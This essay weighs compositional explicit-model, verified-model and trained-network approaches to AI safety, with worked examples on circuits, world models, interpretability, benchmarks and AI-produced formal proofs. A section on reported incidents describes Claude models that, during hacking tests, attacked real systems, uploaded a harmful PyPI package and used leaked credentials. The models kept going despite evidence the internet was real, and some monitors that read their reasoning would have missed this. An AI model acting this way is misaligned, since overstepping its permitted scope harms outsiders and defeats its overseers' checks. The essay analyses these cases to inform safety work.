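The proof works by making the agent choose between goals. Suppose someone wants to know how often the robot's attempts to dock succeed. They offer it a choice between succeeding at most k times in 100 attempts and succeeding more than k times. The robot's first action commits it to one of these goals. If the true success rate is 90%, a perfect agent picks "more than k" for every k up to 89 and "at most k" from 90 onwards. The value of k at which it switches therefore reveals the success rate without anyone looking inside the robot.

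If an agent with δ = 0.1 can handle goals of 101 steps, the formula guarantees an estimate within about 0.045 of the true 0.9. At 1,001 steps, the estimate is within about 0.014. So long-term planning requires an accurate model. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a model.

They tested a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, though the environment was tiny.

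Safety engineers care most about accidents that are rare or cause permanent damage. The theorem is least informative about rare events. If the true chance of a fall is 0.2%, the same agent with 101-step goals could yield an estimate that is off by almost 0.7 percentage points, which is too inaccurate to enforce a cap of 1%. The theorem also excludes permanent damage, such as a robot that breaks beyond repair, because it requires every state to be reachable from every other.

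Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the other restrictions by showing that agents must contain a world model even if they choose partly at random or see only part of their environment. Cifuentes also shows that the result holds for agents with a narrower range of goals. ARIA funded this work, which makes sense because Richens and colleagues hope to use the theorem to extract world models from capable agents. Safety proposals such as Dalrymple's could then use those models, so people wouldn't have to write them by hand.

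The result weakens one argument for Smithe's approach, since an agent can have a world model without anyone designing it. But the procedure recovers a table of probabilities for states the questioner can already name. It doesn't divide the world into parts that an expert could check one at a time, as the technician could with the alarm. It also doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan. Richens and colleagues take the theorem as a reason to build agents with explicit models, because if an agent has to learn a model anyway, designers may as well get the benefits of seeing it.

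### Reading a network from the inside

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network has learned by studying the numbers inside it. In 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, became less hopeful about the field. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argued that interpretability was unlikely to become reliable enough to show that an advanced system isn't deceiving people. He still thought it useful as one safeguard among several.

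One obstacle was the standard view that a single neuron, the basic unit of a network, usually mixes unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimating that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately. Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

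These findings make networks look more readable than many researchers had thought, but they don't settle Nanda's doubt. To rule out deception, researchers would also have to work out what the neurons do in combination and account for the ones they can't read. The network's connections are all recorded, so in principle its parts determine the whole, as in a wiring diagram. But a large model has billions of connections, and nobody chose them to be easy for people to follow.

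## Where the three views part, and the evidence

People can follow Smithe's diagrams more easily than a network's connections, but a system that people can follow may still be unsafe because its parts interact badly or its model of the world is wrong. It may also do its job worse than a trained network, or take too much effort to verify.

### Do safe parts make a safe whole?

Suppose two electric heaters share a circuit with a 13-amp fuse. Each draws 8 amps, within its own limit of 10, so an inspector who tested them separately would pass both. Together they draw 16 amps and overload the fuse.

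Lowering the limit to 6.5 amps per heater would make any two safe together, but it would also reject an 8-amp heater running alone, which is harmless. A switch that lets only one heater run at a time would work better. The inspector would then have to judge the heaters and the switch together, because what one heater does would depend on the other. Smithe's mathematics allows for this. Two systems side by side always form a joint system, but, as Smithe points out, not every joint system splits into two separate ones.

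So Smithe argues that safe parts are not enough, but that one can use the parts and how they interact to work out whether the whole is safe. Dalrymple would state the 13-amp limit once, for the whole circuit, and have a model checker test it. That catches the overload immediately, but the work grows quickly with the number of parts. Supporters of trained networks would mostly test the finished system, and they might never test it with both heaters on at once.

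Smithe supports this answer with an analogy to a theorem about steady states, which are states that a system stays in while its input doesn't change. Spivak (2015) proves in *The steady states of coupled dynamical systems compose according to matrix arithmetic* that the steady states of a whole system can be calculated from those of its parts and their wiring. Each part has a table that counts its steady states for every combination of input and output. Multiplying two parts' tables as matrices gives the table for the two parts connected in a chain.

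For example, suppose a thermostat controls a single heater, and both can fail. The thermostat can jam in the "on" position, and the heater's relay can weld shut, so that it draws 8 amps whatever the thermostat does. In a warm room, the thermostat has one steady state that signals "on" (jammed) and one that signals "off" (working normally). The heater's table is:

| Signal from thermostat | Steady states drawing 8 amps | Steady states drawing nothing |
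|---|---|---|
| On | 2 (running, welded) | 0 |
| Off | 1 (welded) | 1 (idle) |

The heater therefore runs in a warm room in 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3 steady states, all of which involve a fault. This method saves more work in longer chains. Ten parts with ten states each have ten billion joint states, but the calculation multiplies only ten tables, whose size depends on the parts' inputs and outputs.

A system with a safe steady state can still be unsafe before it reaches that state. If two heaters each draw 8 amps while warming up and 5 amps afterwards, the steady total of 10 is within the fuse's rating, but the start-up total of 16 exceeds it. Smithe writes only that judging constraints in different surroundings is "formally much like" Spivak's result. To settle the matter, someone would have to prove a similar theorem for the conditions safety engineers care about, such as a limit that must hold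 at every moment or a cap on the chance of an accident.

Some of Smithe's joint work gives a reason for doubt. Jules Hedges conjectured the Bayesian chain rule in 2019, a few months before Smithe proved it. In *Passive Inference is Compositional, Active Inference is Emergent*, a post for the CyberCat Institute (2024), Hedges considers a system that has to learn approximate inverses for a chain of stages. If the model is fixed, the system can reach the right inverse for the whole chain by learning the inverse of the last stage first and then working backwards. Hedges and Smithe conjecture that this also works if all the stages learn at the same time, which would let many processors share the job.

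They think it breaks down if the system also has to learn the model. The right inverse for the second stage depends on the prior that the first stage passes to it, and this prior changes as the first stage learns. Hedges concludes that such a system "can fail to converge to true beliefs, even in a stationary environment".

A simpler version of the problem appears in the technician's model. With the original numbers, parts run hot 17% of the time and the alarm sounds 31.9% of the time. Suppose the first stage wrongly learns that parts run hot only 5% of the time, and the second stage learns a false alarm rate of about 29% instead of 20%, which offsets the error. The model still predicts the right number of alarms. But when the alarm sounds, the model gives a 14% chance that the part is hot, instead of 48%.

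The conjecture is about learning rather than choosing actions, but active inference links the two. Hedges explains that a prediction such as "my arm will rise" also serves as a command to lift the arm. A stage that changes its predictions may therefore change what the system does and which observations the other stages learn from.

Choosing actions raises another difficulty. Suppose each of the two heaters has a controller that switches it on when its room is cold. Either heater can safely be on if the other is off. In the technician's model, the first stage can compute its prior and pass it to the second. The controllers can't do the same, because each needs the other's decision before making its own. One of Smithe's manager agents could decide for both, but someone would have to check its decisions against the whole circuit's limit.

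Hedges hopes that the interaction between stages might be the source of intelligence and creativity. For a safety engineer, that would be bad news, because the most capable behaviour would also be the hardest to predict from the parts. So far, nobody has proved this or tested it in an experiment. Hedges planned to build small prototypes, starting with the case where the model is fixed.

### Does the model match the world?

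Suppose an engineer proves that the heaters together never draw more than 13 amps, and then someone plugs a kettle into the same circuit. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover the circuit with the kettle added.

All three approaches face a gap between model and world. Smithe acknowledges it, and Dalrymple would narrow it with human review and ranges of probabilities. Supporters of trained networks would rely on wide experience and testing, so that the system copes with situations nobody wrote down.

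Recent accidents show how badly a mismatch can turn out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking skills. The testers gave each model a fictional scenario and a secret to retrieve from a target machine. They told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. They also didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

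In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, a public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped.

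In July, Anthropic attributed these incidents mainly to operational failures and mistaken beliefs. By September, it thought the models had been biased towards continuing when they interpreted the evidence, and had been reckless. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly acted as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A correct world model would therefore not have been enough, because the agent also has to care about what the world model predicts.

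Anthropic doesn't discuss Smithe's framework, so applying the case to it is an inference. An interface can list the requests an agent may send over a network without showing whether a simulator or a real company will receive them, so a type check would pass the same request in both cases. If the designers had proved an attack harmless by assuming that the test was isolated from the internet, the proof would have been valid, but the attack would still have done damage.

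An explicit model could have helped if it had included the possibility of a mistake. Suppose the designers give a 1% probability to the test being connected to the internet, and forbid any action with more than a 0.1% chance of harming outsiders. The agent then can't attack even at the start. If it sees a reply that is 50 times as likely from the real internet as from a simulator, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a connection to about 34%. An agent that approximates the rule well has less room for the biased reading that Anthropic found. But if the designers had set the probability to zero, no evidence could have raised it.

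An outside check might not have done better. When Anthropic later tested several monitors on the incidents, its new live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behaviour reliably. But monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A verifier that relies on the agent's account of the world could fail in the same way. This favours Dalrymple's separate model, although the people who set up the tests also thought the tests were isolated.

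The incidents are awkward for supporters of trained networks too, since Anthropic's tests before release hadn't led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

No proof can show that a model includes everything that matters. Researchers could still compare the approaches by testing each system in surroundings that differ from its model or training in ways its designers don't know about. They would count how often each system detects the difference and stops before causing harm.

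### Can explicit models compete?

To be useful, a safe agent must also be able to do its job. Ensuring this is a bigger problem for Smithe than for Dalrymple, who can leave the work to a neural network. The best evidence that agents with explicit models can perform well comes from two 2025 papers by researchers at VERSES, the company that funded Smithe's work.

*AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that learns simple video games without a neural network. One part of its model groups pixels into objects, and another sorts the objects into types. A third holds a library of simple motions, such as falling and bouncing, and a fourth learns how objects affect each other and the score. The program adds components when the existing ones don't fit new data, and regularly merges redundant ones.

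Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on ten games of their own design, allowing 10,000 steps of play in each. They compared it with two neural-network systems, BBF and DreamerV3, which also started from scratch. AXIOM had a higher average score than both in six games, including Gold, where it scored 190 and the other systems scored below zero. It tied with the better of them in two games and averaged lower than both in the remaining two, Cross and Drive, although Heins and colleagues write that it did better or about as well in every game. AXIOM used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

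These results support the use of explicit objects more than they support active inference. When the researchers removed the part of the planning rule that rewards the agent for gaining information, which is characteristic of active inference, the average score rose in eight of the ten games. They also acknowledge that they built the assumptions about objects into the program by hand. The games suit those assumptions because they consist of single-coloured shapes moving along smooth paths. With more practice, the rivals improved in the games where they had seemed to learn nothing.

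The experiment does offer some evidence on whether people can understand and correct explicit models. When the researchers changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, AXIOM treated them as new types and had to relearn how they moved. Because the researchers could see how the model identified objects, they could set it to identify them by shape alone, which restored its performance.

The second paper is about a simulated household robot with wheels and an arm. Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks*, used the Habitat benchmark, in which the robot has to tidy a house, move groceries and set a table. A high-level model chooses skills such as picking up an object, and lower levels turn them into movements. If a grasp fails, the robot tries again from another direction. The table compares its success rates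 with those of the best earlier system, which used trained skills:

| Task | Active inference | Trained skills |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy the house | 72.5% | 71% |
| Move groceries | 77% | 64% |
| Set the table | 50% | 29% |
| Average | 66.5% | 54.7% |

The earlier system needed 100 million steps of training for each of seven skills, while Pezzato and colleagues adjusted each skill by hand over a few attempts. But they gave the robot a floor map and told it the state of the drawers and fridge. The benchmark also makes grasping easy, because an object within 15 centimetres of the gripper snaps into it. The result suggests that engineers who already know a lot about a task can replace much training with an explicit model.

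VERSES had a commercial interest in both results. On its *Active Inference Research* web page, the company advertises that AXIOM beat Google DeepMind's DreamerV3 and that its robot system outperformed others on Habitat. Neither result tests Smithe's mathematics. Heins and colleagues don't use polynomial interfaces to describe AXIOM's design, and Pezzato and colleagues don't cite Smithe. The robot's layers loosely resemble Smithe's managers, because an action at one level sets the goal for the level below, but nobody type-checked the robot's plans or proved anything about its safety.

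Meanwhile, general-purpose neural agents are now being tested on paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

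These numbers aren't comparable with the VERSES results, because AXIOM's games measure how fast a program learns from scratch, while the index measures what an agent can do after very extensive training. Still, no agent built on an explicit model has shown nearly as wide a range of abilities. A fair comparison would give both kinds of system the same tasks and information, and would account for the engineers' time. Smithe's approach might not have to do better on every task. In a narrow job such as running a power grid, operators might accept a less capable agent in return for a proof that it stays within limits.

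### Is verification affordable?

Until recently, formal proofs arguably took too much work to be practical. A proof written for a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every logical step, must include even the steps that mathematicians skip as obvious. According to Math Inc. (2026), a company that uses AI to write such proofs, the largest projects by human teams rarely exceed 500,000 lines and can take a decade or more.

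AI has changed this quickly. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* notes that the project had been expected to take years. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports that Claude finished it in 11 days. The following month, the company Axiom Math (separate from VERSES's AXIOM) released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. That is about 1.8 million lines a day, nearly the size of the whole of Mathlib, a shared library that more than 600 people have been building since 2017.

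Line counts are a crude measure, since AI agents may write longer proofs than people would. But Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the checking also found a flaw in a published argument for one of the theorems involved. They avoided it by taking another route.

This is good news for both Smithe and Dalrymple, whose plans need many proofs about complicated systems. As with Ammann's certificates, nobody has to trust the AI that produces a proof, or read all 43 million lines. But proofs about AI systems may be harder to get. Axiom's agents had a human proof to follow, and mathematicians already believed the theorem. A new controller has no earlier proof, and the claim that it is safe may be false.

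Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't help much with choosing what to prove. Mathematicians agree on the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which fits in a sentence. "The robot doesn't harm anyone" has no such agreed statement, and stating it precisely requires a definition of harm and a model of the house. An AI could easily prove that two heaters stay below 13 amps, but someone still has to check the fuse and notice that a kettle is plugged in too. People also have to read the world model, however long it is, because a proof checker can check a long proof for them but can't check whether the model is true. As proofs get easier to produce, writing and reviewing models and specifications will therefore make up more of the work of verification.

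AI can also help draft these, as Dalrymple always intended. Neural networks wrote the recent proofs and a conventional program checked them, which suggests that the three approaches may combine. An explicit model like Smithe's could supply the statements to prove about an agent, even if the agent were a neural network. Hedges already expects neural networks to do the approximate inference inside Smithe's compositional framework.

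The isolated test environment from Anthropic's incidents would be a good place to try this. The specification is short, requiring only that no message reach the outside world, and engineers can model a network's configuration much more easily than a household. They could then compare the effort of the proof with that of ordinary testing, and have independent reviewers look for connections the model left out.
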